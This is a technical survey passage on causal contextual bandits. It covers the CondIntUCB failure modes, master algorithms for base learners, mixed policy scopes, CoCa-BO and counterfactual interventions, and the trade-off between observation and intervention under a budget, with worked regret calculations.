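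Contexts are rarely equally likely in practice, which reduces the leading term. If context c occurs with probability $p_c$, that term becomes $\sqrt{KT}\sum_c\sqrt{p_c}$. The sum is 32 for 1,024 equally likely contexts, but about 11 if one context accounts for 90% of rounds and the others share the rest equally.

### CondIntUCB: choosing the variable as well

In a conditional bandit the learner also has to choose a variable. Simoes and colleagues do this with an algorithm they call CondIntUCB, which puts one UCB rule on top of the others. In each round, the learner does the following:

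1. For each candidate variable, take the average reward over the rounds in which it chose that variable, and add a UCB margin. Choose the variable with the highest index.
2. Observe the values of that variable's ancestors, which form its context.
3. Consult the UCB copy for that variable and that context, and set the variable to the value with the highest index.
4. Observe the reward, and use it to update both the variable's average and the copy.

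The first step is the weak point because UCB's guarantee assumes that each arm has a fixed mean, but here an arm is a variable whose value another algorithm is still learning to set. In the coin example, X earns about 0.5 while the inner copies are trying both values, and close to 1 once they have learned which to choose. The outer average includes the low early rewards.

This can make the learner give up on the best variable. Suppose the coin example also has a variable W, which is 0 unless the learner sets it. If W is 0, the reward is 1 exactly when X equals U, as before. If W is 1, the reward is 1 with probability 0.9, whatever X and U are. X again has ten ancestors (U and the nine useless coins), but unless the learner sets X, it is a fair coin independent of them. The learner cannot set U. C4 keeps both W and X because each affects the reward directly.

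The best rule for X earns 1, and the best constant for W earns 0.9. W has no ancestors, so the learner has only two constants to compare, and W's average soon approaches 0.9. X's average stays near 0.5 until many contexts have occurred at least three times. If the outer rule is UCB1, it chooses X only about 100 times in the first 10,000 rounds. These plays are spread over 1,024 contexts, so the inner copies learn almost nothing, X's average stays low, and the outer rule continues to choose X rarely. Even after 1,000 plays, X's average would be only about 0.55, and the outer rule would take more than $10^{26}$ rounds to play X that often. In the meantime, the learner loses about 0.1 per round.

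If U were X's only ancestor, the inner copies would learn within a few plays and the outer rule would soon choose X over the other candidates. CondIntUCB is therefore most reliable when the candidates have small contexts. The paper's appendices prove the results about the graph and about C4, but contain no regret bound for CondIntUCB.

A learner that sees all ten coins before choosing a variable can avoid this problem by running a separate UCB algorithm for each context over the four arms do(W=0), do(W=1), do(X=0) and do(X=1). Each arm has a fixed mean within a context, so the ordinary bound applies there with K = 4.

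### Bandits whose arms are learning algorithms

Other researchers have studied the outer problem in a general form, where a master algorithm chooses one of M base algorithms in each round. A base algorithm learns mainly from the rounds in which the master chooses it. In a conditional bandit, each base algorithm would be the per-context bandit for one variable.

*Corralling a Band of Bandit Algorithms* (2016) uses a master designed for adversarial rewards, which may change arbitrarily from round to round, so it does not rely on fixed means. According to *Regret Bound Balancing and Elimination for Model Selection in Bandits and RL* (2020), the guarantee for this approach has the form

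$$\sqrt{MT} + M\,R(T),$$

where R(T) is the regret guarantee of the best base algorithm. The base algorithms must also meet a stability condition, which limits how much their regret can grow when the master runs them only some of the time.

In the example with W and X, M is 2 and R(T) is about $\sqrt{2{,}048\,T}$, so the regret bound is about $92\sqrt{T}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. This bound is better than losing 0.1 per round only after about 845,000 rounds, but the regret eventually falls below that of a learner that stays with W.

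*Best of Both Worlds Model Selection* (2022) notes that the guarantees of adversarial masters are never better than order $\sqrt{T}$, even if the reward distributions are fixed and the base algorithms have logarithmic regret. *Corralling Stochastic Bandit Algorithms* (2020) replaces the first term with a sum of terms of order $(\ln T)^5/\Delta_i$, provided the best action beats every other action by a fixed gap in every round. The improvement appears only in very long experiments, since $(\ln T)^5$ is about 66,000 at T = 10,000.

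*Regret Balancing for Bandit and RL Model Selection* (2020) instead uses a master algorithm that estimates the regret each base algorithm has accumulated in the rounds it was played, and keeps these totals roughly equal. A base algorithm that has been played only a few times has a small total, so the master plays it again even if its average reward is poor.

This would prevent the failure in the example. W loses 0.1 per play relative to the best possible reward of 1, and X at first loses 0.5. Keeping their total losses equal means playing X once for every five plays of W, and more often as X's inner copies improve. X would therefore reach 2,000 plays within about 12,000 rounds, whereas the outer UCB plays it about 100 times in 10,000 rounds. A real learner has to estimate the best possible reward, so the balance would be less exact. CondIntUCB uses none of these masters.

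### Simulations on four networks

Simoes and colleagues tested CondIntUCB, with and without pruning by C4, on four bnlearn networks: *asia* (a small model of lung disease), *sachs* (a model of protein signaling in immune cells), *child* (a model for diagnosing heart disease in newborns) and *pathfinder* (a model for diagnosing lymph-node disease). In each network, the reward was the variable with more than one parent that had the most ancestors. Without pruning, every ancestor of the reward was a candidate.

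For the three smaller networks, the published graphs give these numbers of candidates, and of inner UCB copies if the learner keeps one for every variable and context:

| Network | Candidates, all ancestors | Candidates after C4 | Inner copies, all ancestors | Inner copies after C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *asia* | 6 | 3 | 24 | 19 |
| *sachs* | 5 | 3 | 121 | 85 |
| *child* | 7 | 4 | 327 | 302 |

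C4 removes almost half of the candidates in *child* but only 8% of the inner copies, because the variables it keeps have much larger contexts than those it drops.

The regret curves average 500 runs for each of the three smaller networks and 300 for *pathfinder*. In all four networks, regret was lower with pruning and levelled off sooner, so the learner found a good variable earlier.

These curves include only the loss from choosing the wrong variable, which is just part of the regret defined above. A learner that always chooses the right variable but often sets it to a poor value would have a flat curve. Simoes and colleagues chose this measure to see how pruning affects the choice of variable.

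The best variable was estimated as the one that most runs rated best at the end of training. If the outer rule makes the same mistake in most runs, the measured regret doesn't include it. In the example with W and X, nearly every run would end by rating W best, so a learner that always chose W would appear to have no regret while losing 0.1 per round. The simulations are good evidence that pruning speeds up CondIntUCB, but they don't show that CondIntUCB settles on the truly best variable.

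The number of contexts quickly became a practical problem. The three smaller networks took about 12 hours on a laptop. *Pathfinder* had so many combinations of ancestor values that it exceeded the laptop's 16 GB of memory, so Simoes and colleagues moved it to a server with 350 GB allocated. They had chosen all four networks partly because the reward had few enough ancestors to make the experiment feasible.

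### Sharing data between contexts

Per-context UCB learns nothing about one context from another. To do better, the learner needs some assumption that connects them.

The learner can limit the rules it considers. *Corralling a Band of Bandit Algorithms* lists a regret bound of order $\sqrt{KT\ln|\Theta|}$, ignoring other logarithms, for the contextual algorithm ILOVETOCONBANDITS, where $|\Theta|$ is the number of rules in a chosen set. If the set contains all $K^C$ rules, this is $\sqrt{CKT\ln K}$, about the same as for per-context UCB. But only 22 rules depend on at most one of the ten binary variables: two constants, plus "copy it" and "do the opposite" for each variable. If the learner considers only these, the leading term at T = 10,000 falls from about 4,500 to about 250.

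The smaller bound applies only to regret relative to the best of those 22 rules. If the best rule overall depends on two variables, the learner may lose a constant amount of reward per round, and the bound does not include this loss.

A causal graph offers another way to share data between contexts, because different contexts often act on the reward through the same mechanisms. Suppose ten binary context variables affect the reward only through five binary variables that the learner observes after each round. Each of these five has X and two of the context variables as parents, and no context variable is redundant. The learner then estimates one probability for each combination of a variable's parent values, which means 8 for each of the five variables and 32 for the reward. Each round provides data on six of these 72 probabilities, whereas a per-context bandit has 2,048 means to estimate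 and updates one per round.

The algorithms in *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits*, which learn tables of this kind when there are no hidden confounders, also work with contexts. The context must include all the ancestors of its own variables, so that no intervention can change it. When a context arrives, the learner uses the tables to calculate each arm's expected reward in that context, even if it has never occurred before.

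With A arms and C contexts, the paper's version of causal Thompson sampling has a Bayesian regret bound of

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\,A\,C\,T\ln A}.$$

This is about as large as the per-context bound, since it again leaves out the benefit of sharing. The factor $C\ln A$ is the entropy of the best rule when the learner starts with no idea which arm is best in any context. Prior knowledge can reduce it. If the learner knew that the same arm was best in every context, the entropy would be at most $\ln A$ and C would disappear from the bound. With two arms, 1,024 contexts and T = 10,000, the bound would fall from about 2,660 to 83.

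In the paper's simulations with 4 and 9 arms, the best arm depended on a context with three possible values. The UCB and Thompson sampling baselines kept a separate record for each pair of context and arm, which made 12 and 27 records. The causal algorithms beat these baselines, so the results show that sharing data between pairs helps, but they don't show how much it would help with a thousand contexts.

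### Choosing which contexts to learn about

A company that tests changes to its software can often choose which users take part in an experiment. *Causal Contextual Bandits with Targeted Interventions* (Subramanian and Ravindran, 2022) gives the learner similar control in a contextual bandit with a known causal graph. The learner aims to learn a rule that maps contexts to actions. During training, it can either wait for a context to arrive and then choose an action, or run a targeted intervention, in which it chooses both the action and the subset of the population that receives it.

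In Subramanian and Ravindran's setting, the learner always intervenes on the same variable, whose only arrow goes to the reward. In a conditional causal bandit, the learner must also choose which variable to intervene on. Subramanian and Ravindran prove a regret bound for their algorithm, which outperformed the baselines on synthetic problems and on problems modeled on real ones.

Shahverdikondori, Etesami and Kiyavash (2026), in *Active Context Selection Improves Simple Regret in Contextual Bandits*, calculate how much a learner gains from choosing the context when no graph connects the contexts. After T rounds the learner recommends one action for each context. Its simple regret is the average gap in expected reward between the best action and the recommended one, weighted by how common each context is in the population.

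Let $p_j$ be the share of context j in the population and $q_j$ its share of the experiment. With K actions, the gap of the recommendation for context j is of order $\sqrt{K/(q_jT)}$ in the worst case, so the weighted average is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{K}{T}}\sum_j\frac{p_j}{\sqrt{q_j}}.$$

If contexts arrive at random, $q_j = p_j$ and the sum is $\sum_j\sqrt{p_j}$. A learner that can choose the contexts minimizes the sum by making $q_j$ proportional to $p_j^{2/3}$, which gives $\left(\sum_j p_j^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}$. Rare contexts then get more rounds than they would at random, because an extra round improves a context's recommendation more when that context has had few rounds.

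For example, suppose one context makes up 90% of the population and 100 others make up 0.1% each. The best allocation gives the common context 48% of the rounds instead of 90%, and each rare one 0.52%. The sum falls from 4.11 to 2.69, so the worst-case regret is about a third lower. With k contexts, the improvement can be a factor of up to order $k^{1/4}$, but there is none if all contexts are equally common.

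Targeted recruitment often costs more, so choosing the context in every round may be too expensive. In the example, the learner can reach the best allocation by choosing the context in 46% of the rounds and letting it arrive at random in the rest. If the learner doesn't know the population shares, it can first estimate them from contexts that arrive at random. Shahverdikondori and colleagues prove that an algorithm that does this matches the best rate up to a constant factor in a long enough experiment.

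These results are for simple regret, so they suit a training period that ends before the learner applies its rule. A clinic that must treat every patient who arrives cannot use them to reduce its regret, because it cannot choose who arrives.

In some experiments, there is no time for feedback between rounds. In a later paper, *Causal contextual bandits with one shot data integration*, Subramanian and Ravindran let the learner run many targeted experiments at once within a budget, so it must decide in advance which context-action pairs to test. Their algorithm chooses the pairs using a new entropy-like measure, and they tested the algorithm on synthetic data and a real dataset.

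Sometimes the learner can influence the context without being able to choose it. An online shop can decide where to advertise, which affects who visits, and then decide what to show each visitor. Madhavan, Maiti and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Contextual Bandits with Adaptive Context*, study this two-stage problem. An initial intervention $a_0$ determines the probability of each context, and the learner sees the context before it chooses the final intervention. The best initial intervention maximizes

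$$\sum_c P(c \mid a_0)\,\max_a \mu_a(c).$$

The value of a first-stage intervention depends on how well the learner can act in each context that may follow, so the learner has to explore both stages together. Madhavan and colleagues use convex optimization to divide the exploration. Their bound on simple regret depends on a number calculated from the problem's causal structure, and they prove that the bound is close to the best possible for a large class of problems.

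## Choosing what to observe before acting

A per-context bandit starts with one variable to set and a fixed list of variables to observe, but many decision-makers can choose which variables to set and which to observe. A hospital might control both a patient's medication and diet, and could let each depend on age, test results, both or neither. Observing more variables can improve a decision rule, but it also multiplies the number of contexts the learner must learn about.

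### Mixed policy scopes

Lee and Bareinboim, in *Characterizing Optimal Mixed Policies* (2020), describe such a choice by a mixed policy scope, which is a set of pairs:

$$S = \{\langle X_1, \mathbf{C}_1\rangle, \langle X_2, \mathbf{C}_2\rangle, \ldots\}.$$

Each pair consists of a variable to set and the context its rule may use. Variables in no pair keep their natural equations. An empty context gives a hard intervention.

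To apply a scope to the graph, we delete every arrow, including dashed ones, into each variable the scope sets. We then draw an arrow to that variable from each variable in its context. The new graph must have no loops, so a rule cannot respond to its own effects.

Adding a variable to a context never lowers the best achievable reward, because the rule doesn't have to use that variable, but setting an additional variable can lower that reward, as fixing X did in the running example.

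### A graph with fifteen scopes

In their 2026 introduction to causal reinforcement learning, Bareinboim and colleagues work through a small graph with the arrows X₁ → X₂, C → X₂, C → Y and X₂ → Y. A hidden confounder U₁ affects X₁ and C, and another, U₂, affects X₂ and Y. The learner can set X₁ and X₂, and can observe C and X₁.

The agent can leave X₁ alone, set it to a constant, or set it in response to C. It can leave X₂ alone, set it without context, or set it in response to C, X₁, or both. These three options for X₁ and five for X₂ make 15 scopes.

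In their model every variable is binary, U₁ and U₂ are fair coins, and the noise N equals 1 with probability 0.2. The equations are

$$X_1 = U_1 \oplus N, \qquad C = U_1, \qquad X_2 = U_2 \oplus X_1 \oplus C,$$

and the reward is 1 if C = 1 or X₂ = U₂. If the learner leaves X₂ alone, X₂ equals U₂ exactly when X₁ equals C, so the rule X₁ = C earns 1 every time. If the learner sets X₂, it can match U₂ only by luck. A contextual bandit that sets both variables and observes everything earns 0.75, however long it runs.

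In this model the constant X₁ = 0 also earns 1, because the reward is certain whenever C = 1. The example therefore shows the harm in setting X₂ but not the value of observing C. A variant in which C has no direct effect on the reward fits the same graph and shows both:

| What the learner sets | Number of scopes | Best mean reward, original model | Best mean reward, variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
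| X₁, to a constant | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| X₁, in response to C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₂, with or without X₁ | 12 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

### Removing redundant and dominated scopes

Lee and Bareinboim's basic test removes scopes with redundant parts. A scope passes if its changed graph meets two conditions:

- Every variable that the scope sets has a directed path to the reward.
- Every context variable provides information about the reward beyond what the rest of its context provides, even after we delete the variable whose rule uses it.

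Setting X₂ in response to both C and X₁ fails the second condition, because X₁ adds no useful information once the learner knows C. Setting both X₁ and X₂ in response to C fails the first condition, because X₂ no longer depends on X₁, so X₁ has no path to the reward.

Seven scopes pass. Some of them can still never beat another scope, whatever the equations:

| Scope | Deterministic rules | At least matched by |
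|---|---|---|
| Set nothing | 1 | X₁ given C |
| X₁ constant | 2 | X₁ given C |
| X₁ given C | 4 | (keep) |
| X₂ constant | 2 | X₂ given C |
| X₂ given X₁ | 4 | X₂ given C |
| X₂ given C | 4 | (keep) |
| X₁ given C, and X₂ given X₁ | 16 | X₂ given C |

The first row follows from the averaging argument used for POMISs, applied separately for each value of C. In the last row, X₁ only passes information about C to X₂, which could respond to C directly.

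The graph does not show which of the two remaining scopes is better. In both models above, setting X₁ based on C is best. But if the reward equaled X₂, setting X₂ to 1 would earn 1 every time, while a rule for X₁ might have no effect.

Bareinboim and colleagues ran UCB on the original model with four lists of scopes, averaging over 100 runs. Regret was 1,134.8 with all 15 scopes, 195.0 with only the non-redundant ones, and 49.6 with the two that can be best. If each deterministic rule counts as an arm, these lists have 189, 33 and 8 arms, so regret fell almost in proportion to the number of arms. The contextual bandit that always set both variables had a regret of 3,198.4, which would keep growing by 0.25 per round.

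Lee and Bareinboim's criteria for discarding dominated scopes are sufficient but not necessary, so they leave some pairs of scopes undecided. The POMIS test is complete for hard interventions, but finding a complete test for scopes with contexts remains an open problem. A learner that uses the current criteria may therefore spend extra rounds on scopes that can never be best, but it will not discard the best decision rule.

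### When observing more cannot help

A context can pass the basic test and still be useless. Suppose two departments each choose 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 if they choose the same number. Both can see the result of a coin flip that affects nothing else. If both copy the result, they always agree. The basic test keeps the coin in both contexts because each department can use it to predict the other's choice. But they would also always agree if both always chose 0, without looking at the coin.

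The general argument is another average. Write $\mu(c)$ for the mean reward of the departments' rules when the coin shows c. Both departments can act as if the coin always showed the better side, and

$$\sum_c P(c)\,\mu(c) \le \max_c \mu(c).$$

So the best rules do not need the coin. Lee and Bareinboim call a scope non-redundant under optimality if, in at least one model, dropping any of its actions or contexts lowers the best achievable reward.

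Dropping one context can make another unnecessary. In one of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples, the rule for X₂ uses C₃, while the rule for X₁ uses C₁ and C₂. The rule for X₁ uses C₂ only to infer how the learner set X₂. By the coin argument, the learner can treat C₃ as a constant, which makes X₂ a constant too. C₂ then adds no information about X₂, so the rule for X₁ needs only C₁.

Another shortcut is possible because the learner never needs randomness to follow the best rules in a scope. If the learner sets X₁ from C by a fixed rule and also uses C to set X₂, it doesn't need to observe X₁ when setting X₂, because it can work out X₁ from C.

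Adding a needless variable to the context weakens UCB1's regret guarantee. A fair coin, for example, splits the data between two copies of the algorithm. Over 10,000 rounds, this raises the bound on plays of an arm with a gap of 0.4 from 465 to about 860. Five such coins create 32 copies and raise the bound to about 9,300, which is nearly the total number of rounds.

### Searching over scopes when variables are continuous

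Doses and temperatures can take any value in a range, so the learner cannot keep an average for each value. Bayesian optimization instead fits a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions, to the results so far. This gives an estimate and a margin of error for every value, even untried ones.

Arsenyan, Grosnit and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Causal Bayesian Optimisation*, combine this method with a search over scopes. Their algorithm, CoCa-BO, works as follows:

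1. Before the first round, check all scopes and list those that could be best.
2. In each round, choose a scope with a UCB rule.
3. Observe that scope's context, and use its Gaussian process to choose values for the variables it sets.
4. Observe the reward, and update both the scope's index and its Gaussian process.

CondIntUCB's outer rule can stop choosing a good variable because it averages the rewards received, including the low early ones. CoCa-BO instead averages the optimistic estimates it made each time it played a scope. Those estimates stay high while the learner is uncertain about the scope, which keeps the learner from abandoning a good scope after poor early rewards.

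This difference allows an upper bound on regret of order $d\sqrt{mT}$, up to logarithmic factors, for m scopes and sufficiently smooth reward functions drawn from the assumed Gaussian processes. Here d is the most variables that any scope sets or the most that any scope observes, whichever is greater. If one scope is clearly best, the factor $\sqrt{m}$ disappears from the leading term.

One test shows why both the graph and the context matter. U₁ and U₂ are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. Without intervention, X₁ and C both equal U₁, and

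$$X_2 = U_2\,e^{-(X_1+C)^2}, \qquad Y = U_2X_2 + C.$$

Setting X₁ = −C makes X₂ equal U₂ and gives a mean reward of 1/3. The best constant value of X₁ gives about 0.249, so a learner that ignores the context loses at least 1/12 per round. Any rule that sets X₂ based on C gives a mean reward of zero, because it removes the effect of U₂ on X₂. A standard contextual method that sets both variables therefore loses 1/3 per round.

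Over 700 rounds and 110 runs, CoCa-BO came to set X₁ in response to C, and its average regret per round kept falling, while that of the standard contextual method stayed constant. In a different model for the same graph, where setting both variables did no harm, the standard method converged faster because it did not have to search over scopes.

Arsenyan and colleagues also simulated a medical problem in which the learner can observe a patient's age and body mass index and chooses doses of aspirin and statin to lower the patient's PSA, a marker for prostate cancer. A method that ignores context has four POMISs to try: neither drug, aspirin alone, statin alone, or both. With context, only one scope is worth trying, in which both doses depend on age and body mass index. CoCa-BO had much lower regret even when the same doses were best for everyone, because the other method kept switching between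 its four sets. When the best doses differed between patients, the other method could not converge.

CoCa-BO is hard to use on a large graph, mainly because the running time of its first step grows exponentially with the number of variables. It also fits a separate Gaussian process for each scope, so a round spent on one scope does not improve the estimates for another.

### The decision-maker's own inclination as a context

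People often lean toward an action before they decide. If a hidden confounder affects both that inclination and the reward, the inclination helps predict the reward.

Bareinboim and colleagues built their 2015 casino around this idea. It has two slot machines, and gamblers' choices depend on whether they are drunk and whether a machine is blinking. The gamblers don't realize this, but the casino does, and it sets the chance of winning accordingly. The four cases are equally common:

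| Gambler | Blinking? | Inclined to play | Chance of winning on machine 1 | Chance of winning on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | No | Machine 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober | Yes | Machine 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk | No | Machine 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Drunk | Yes | Machine 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Gamblers who follow their inclinations win 15% of the time. Inspectors who assign machines at random find that each pays out 30% of the time, the legal minimum. A gambler who always goes against their inclination and plays the other machine wins 45% of the time.

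Write $\mu(x \mid x')$ for the mean reward from playing x in rounds where the gambler was about to play x'. An ordinary bandit algorithm can learn only the average over inclinations,

$$\mu_x = \sum_{x'}P(x')\,\mu(x \mid x') \;\le\; \sum_{x'}P(x')\max_a\mu(a \mid x').$$

The right-hand side is the reward from the best rule that uses the inclination. In the casino it is 0.45, while each machine averages 0.30. Ordinary algorithms therefore lose 0.15 per round relative to that rule, whichever machine they choose.

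In simulations of 1,000 rounds, standard Thompson sampling had an average regret of 150.5, while a version that used the inclination as a context had a regret of 11.0.

In a second casino, machine 1 wins 40% of the time in the gamblers' records, and machine 2 wins 15%. In a randomized trial, machine 2 does slightly better, winning 37.5% of the time against 35% for machine 1. The best strategy is again to go against the gambler's inclination, which wins 45% of the time. Standard Thompson sampling had a regret of 83.6, compared with 13.4 for the version that used the inclination.

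The quantity $\mu(x \mid x')$ is a counterfactual when x and x' differ, because it concerns what would happen if someone who was about to play x' played x instead. In general, a learner cannot determine it from passive records or ordinary randomized trials, but can measure it directly by interrupting the choice just before it takes effect. Counterfactual UCB (Ctf-UCB), which Bareinboim and colleagues present in their 2026 introduction, interrupts the choice in every round, records the action x' that the decision-maker is about to take, and runs per-context UCB with x' as the context.

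With K actions there are K inclinations, so the per-context bound gives regret of order at most $K\sqrt{T\ln T}$. In the casino, each copy has one inferior arm with a gap of 0.3. The gap-dependent UCB1 bound limits regret to about 457 over 10,000 rounds, compared with 1,500 for an algorithm that ignores the inclination.

Bareinboim and colleagues also state that ignoring the inclination can cause a loss of at least 0.5 per round. They cite the casino as the example, but its payouts give a loss of only 0.15. A loss of 0.5 would require that the machine the gambler is inclined to play never pays, the other always pays, and both inclinations are equally common.

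The inclination X′, the value X was about to take, also helps in the running example if the learner can observe it together with Z. Since $X' \oplus Z = U \oplus N$, $X' \oplus Z$ equals U in 90% of rounds. Setting X to $X' \oplus Z$ therefore gives an expected reward of 0.9, the same as do(Z=0). Neither value helps alone, because each is independent of U.

If no hidden confounder affects both the inclination and the reward, conditioning on the inclination only slows learning. Using it also requires a person who forms an inclination in every round, so a fully automated system would lose this information. Bareinboim and colleagues suggest limiting how often the system asks a human. In the casino, a learner that knew the payouts but could ask in only 10% of rounds would earn 0.315 on average, barely more than one that never asked.

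### Sending different values to different mechanisms

Intervening on X normally sends the same value to all its children. In *Counterfactual Structural Causal Bandits*, Park and Lee allow actions that can send a different value along each arrow out of X. If X affects W and Z, the action do(Wₓ, Zₓ′) lets W respond as if X were x and Z respond as if X were x′. The best such action is at least as good as the best do(X=x), because the learner can always choose x = x′.

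It can be much better. Suppose U and V are hidden fair coins, $W = X \oplus U$ and $Z = X \oplus V$. The reward is 1 if $W \oplus U = 0$ and $Z \oplus V = 1$, meaning that W received 0 as its input from X and Z received 1. No value of X satisfies both conditions. Fixing W and Z satisfies them in only a quarter of rounds, because W and Z then no longer depend on U and V. The best hard intervention fixes X and one of its children, and earns 0.5. Sending 0 to W and 1 to Z in place of X's value earns 1 every time.

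These actions require unusual experimental access, so a counterfactual may be impossible to carry out even if it has a precise mathematical definition. A company could send two reviewers different versions of the same application, but a doctor cannot give a patient's liver one dose of a pill and the kidneys another. In *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, Park and Lee therefore require the learner to specify which mechanisms can receive different versions of an input in the same round.

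Sending a separate value along each outgoing arrow also increases the number of arms. A binary X with k outgoing arrows has $2^k$ combinations of values instead of two. Park and Lee extend the POMIS test to remove redundant and dominated actions of this kind while always keeping a best one. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* corrects some of the earlier paper's graphical conditions, algorithms and proofs, so its version of the test is preferable.

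## Using earlier data and cheap observation

A learner usually has some data before it first intervenes. For example, a hospital has years of patient records before it tries a new way of choosing treatments, and observing one more patient costs far less than running a trial. The causal graph determines how much such data can help.

### When observation can replace intervention

A back-door path from X to the reward is a path that starts with an arrow into X. Such a path can link X with the reward even if X has no effect on it. The usual remedy is back-door adjustment. We look for a set S of observed variables that contains no descendant of X and blocks every back-door path. We then compare cases that share the same values of S, and average the results over how common those values are:

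$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_s P(y \mid x, s)\,P(s).$$

Suppose half of a clinic's patients are young and half are old, and age affects both treatment and recovery:

| | Young | Old |
|---|---|---|
| Share given treatment 1 | 80% | 20% |
| Recovery on treatment 1 | 60% | 20% |
| Recovery on treatment 0 | 70% | 30% |

In the raw records, 52% of patients on treatment 1 recover, compared with 38% on treatment 0, because most patients on treatment 1 are young. Adjusting for age gives 0.5(0.6) + 0.5(0.2) = 40% for treatment 1 and 50% for treatment 0. If age is the only confounder, these are the true recovery rates under intervention.

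Adjusting for age requires records of each treatment at each age. Lattimore and colleagues give an example where one variable always copies another, so the records can't show what happens when the two differ, even if each value is common.

A hidden confounder of X and the reward creates a back-door path that no observed variable can block. Other formulas sometimes still work. In the chain Z → X → Y with a hidden confounder of Z and Y, for example, the learner can combine the effect of Z on X with the effect of X on Y:

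$$P(y \mid do(z)) = \sum_x P(x \mid z)\sum_{z'} P(y \mid x, z')\,P(z').$$

Jamshidi, Etesami and Kiyavash (2024), in *Confounded Budgeted Causal Bandits*, use a sufficient condition: passive data identifies the effect of a variable if no chain of dashed arrows connects the variable to any of its children. In the running example, Z meets this condition, but X does not, because a dashed arrow connects X to its child Y.

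### One round of observation, many arms

A parallel graph has n independent binary variables, each with an arrow into the reward, and no other arrows. The farmer's problem has this form with n = 3. If the learner can set at most one variable, it has 2n + 1 arms. In a round of do(), every variable takes one of its two values, so the round also counts as a play of the n arms that set a variable to the value it took.

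Observation is less useful for values that rarely occur naturally. Let $q_i$ be the probability that $X_i = 1$ without intervention. Lattimore and colleagues measure the difficulty of the problem by

$$m(q) = \min\left\{\tau \in \{2,\ldots,n\} : \#\{i : \min(q_i, 1-q_i) < 1/\tau\} \le \tau\right\}.$$

The quantity m(q) is roughly the number of arms that observation alone would cover poorly. It is 2 if every variable is a fair coin, and n if no variable ever equals 1 without intervention.

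Take 50 variables, of which 45 equal 1 with probability 0.4 and five with probability 0.01. For τ = 3 or 4, the five rare variables are still more than τ. At τ = 5 they are not, so m(q) = 5. With 1,000 rounds, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Play do() for 500 rounds. For each arm that sets a variable, average the rewards from the rounds in which that variable happened to have that value.
2. Estimate m(q), and list the arms whose values occurred in at most a share 1/m(q) of those rounds. Here these are the five arms that set a rare variable to 1.
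3. Divide the other 500 rounds equally among the listed arms, which gives 100 plays each.
4. Recommend the arm with the highest estimated mean.

Every estimate then rests on about 100 rounds or more. Playing all 101 arms equally often would give about ten rounds each.

The expected simple regret of this algorithm is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{m(q)}{T}\ln\frac{nT}{m(q)}}.$$

Lattimore and colleagues also prove that for any q and any algorithm, some reward function makes simple regret at least of order $\sqrt{m(q)/T}$. An algorithm that ignores the other variables has worst-case simple regret of order $\sqrt{n/T}$. In the example, observation therefore cuts the number of rounds needed about tenfold, ignoring the logarithmic factor.

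The bound applies only to the final recommendation, so multiplying it by T to get $\sqrt{m(q)T}$ does not give a bound on cumulative regret. The algorithm spends half its rounds on do() regardless of the rewards, so if do() has a gap of 0.1, those rounds alone add 0.05T to cumulative regret.

In other graphs, do() may not be the most informative arm. Suppose each variable in a chain copies the one before it, and the first is normally 0. Observation never shows what happens when the variables equal 1, but do($X_1$=1) shows it for all of them at once. For general graphs, Lattimore and colleagues choose arms from a fixed random mixture and reweight each reward by

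$$\frac{P(z \mid a)}{Q(z)},$$

where z is the parent setting that occurred and Q(z) is its probability under the mixture. This turns every round into evidence about every arm $a$. The algorithm ignores rounds in which the ratio is very large, since a few of them could dominate the estimate. Like C-UCB, it needs to know the parent distributions in advance.

### Dividing a budget between observation and intervention

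Nair and colleagues give the learner a budget of B units. A round of observation uses 1 unit, and a round that sets one binary variable uses γ units. They assume no back-door paths from these variables to the reward, so observing a variable at some value counts as a play of the arm that sets it to that value.

We can find the better way to spend money by counting samples. Let p be the probability of the rarest value of any variable. One unit of budget spent on observation yields p samples of that value on average. If the learner instead spends it on interventions, shared among about m(q) rare arms, it yields $1/(\gamma\,m(q))$ plays of each. Observation is therefore better when

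$$\gamma \ge \frac{1}{p\,m(q)}.$$

In the example with 50 variables, p = 0.01 and m(q) = 5, so the threshold is 20. With a budget of 10,000, the learner first spends 5,000 on observation to estimate p and m(q). If an intervention costs 10, the remaining 5,000 buys 100 plays of each rare arm, while more observation would add only 50 samples of each. If an intervention costs 40, it buys only 25 plays of each, so the learner should keep observing.

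Ignoring logarithms, Nair and colleagues state simple-regret bounds of order $\sqrt{1/(pB)}$ above the threshold and $\sqrt{\gamma\,m(q)/B}$ below it. Jamshidi and colleagues report errors in the proofs that affect the validity of these bounds, and prove their own bounds. The counting argument for the threshold does not depend on the proofs containing the reported errors.

For cumulative regret, a budget can also change which arm is best. With a budget of 1,000, repeating do(), which has a mean reward of 0.3 and costs 1, earns 300 on average. Repeating an arm that has a mean reward of 0.9 and costs 5 earns only 180. When the budget is large, the learner should usually repeat the arm with the highest mean reward per unit of cost.

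Jamshidi and colleagues allow hidden confounders and a different cost for each arm. Their algorithm for cumulative regret first tries each arm once. After that, it observes, by playing do(), whenever it has done so fewer than $\beta^2\ln t$ times by round t, and otherwise plays the arm with the highest UCB index. If do() seems worse than the best arm by g in reward per unit of cost, the algorithm sets $\beta^2$ to $8/g^2$, up to a limit of $\ln t$. UCB1 may play an arm with that gap about as often, so the required observation adds little to the order of the regret.

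The algorithm estimates an arm's mean from observation using a formula that multiplies several conditional probabilities. It randomly splits the observed rounds into one group per variable and estimates each variable's conditional probability from its own group. Every variable that the learner can set must meet the condition on dashed arrows, so the method does not cover the running example if the learner can set X.

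For simple regret, Jamshidi and colleagues also consider each arm's cost when deciding which arms occur too rarely to learn about through observation alone. In their simulations, both algorithms did better than earlier methods, even in the settings those methods were designed for.

### How many experiments observation can replace

Zhao and Zhou (2025), in *Causal Bandit over Unknown Graphs*, study a learner that collects $n_e$ samples under the chosen intervention and $n_o$ samples of the undisturbed system in every round. Each of the K arms sets one variable to a fixed value, and all effects are linear with Gaussian noise.

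The BA-UCB algorithm (back-door adjustment UCB) estimates an arm's mean in two ways and combines the estimates in a single index. It averages the rewards under the intervention, and it regresses the reward on the intervened variable and an adjustment set in the observational data. The learner doesn't know the graph, so it tests possible adjustment sets by comparing the two estimates, and rejects a set if they differ by more than chance would explain.

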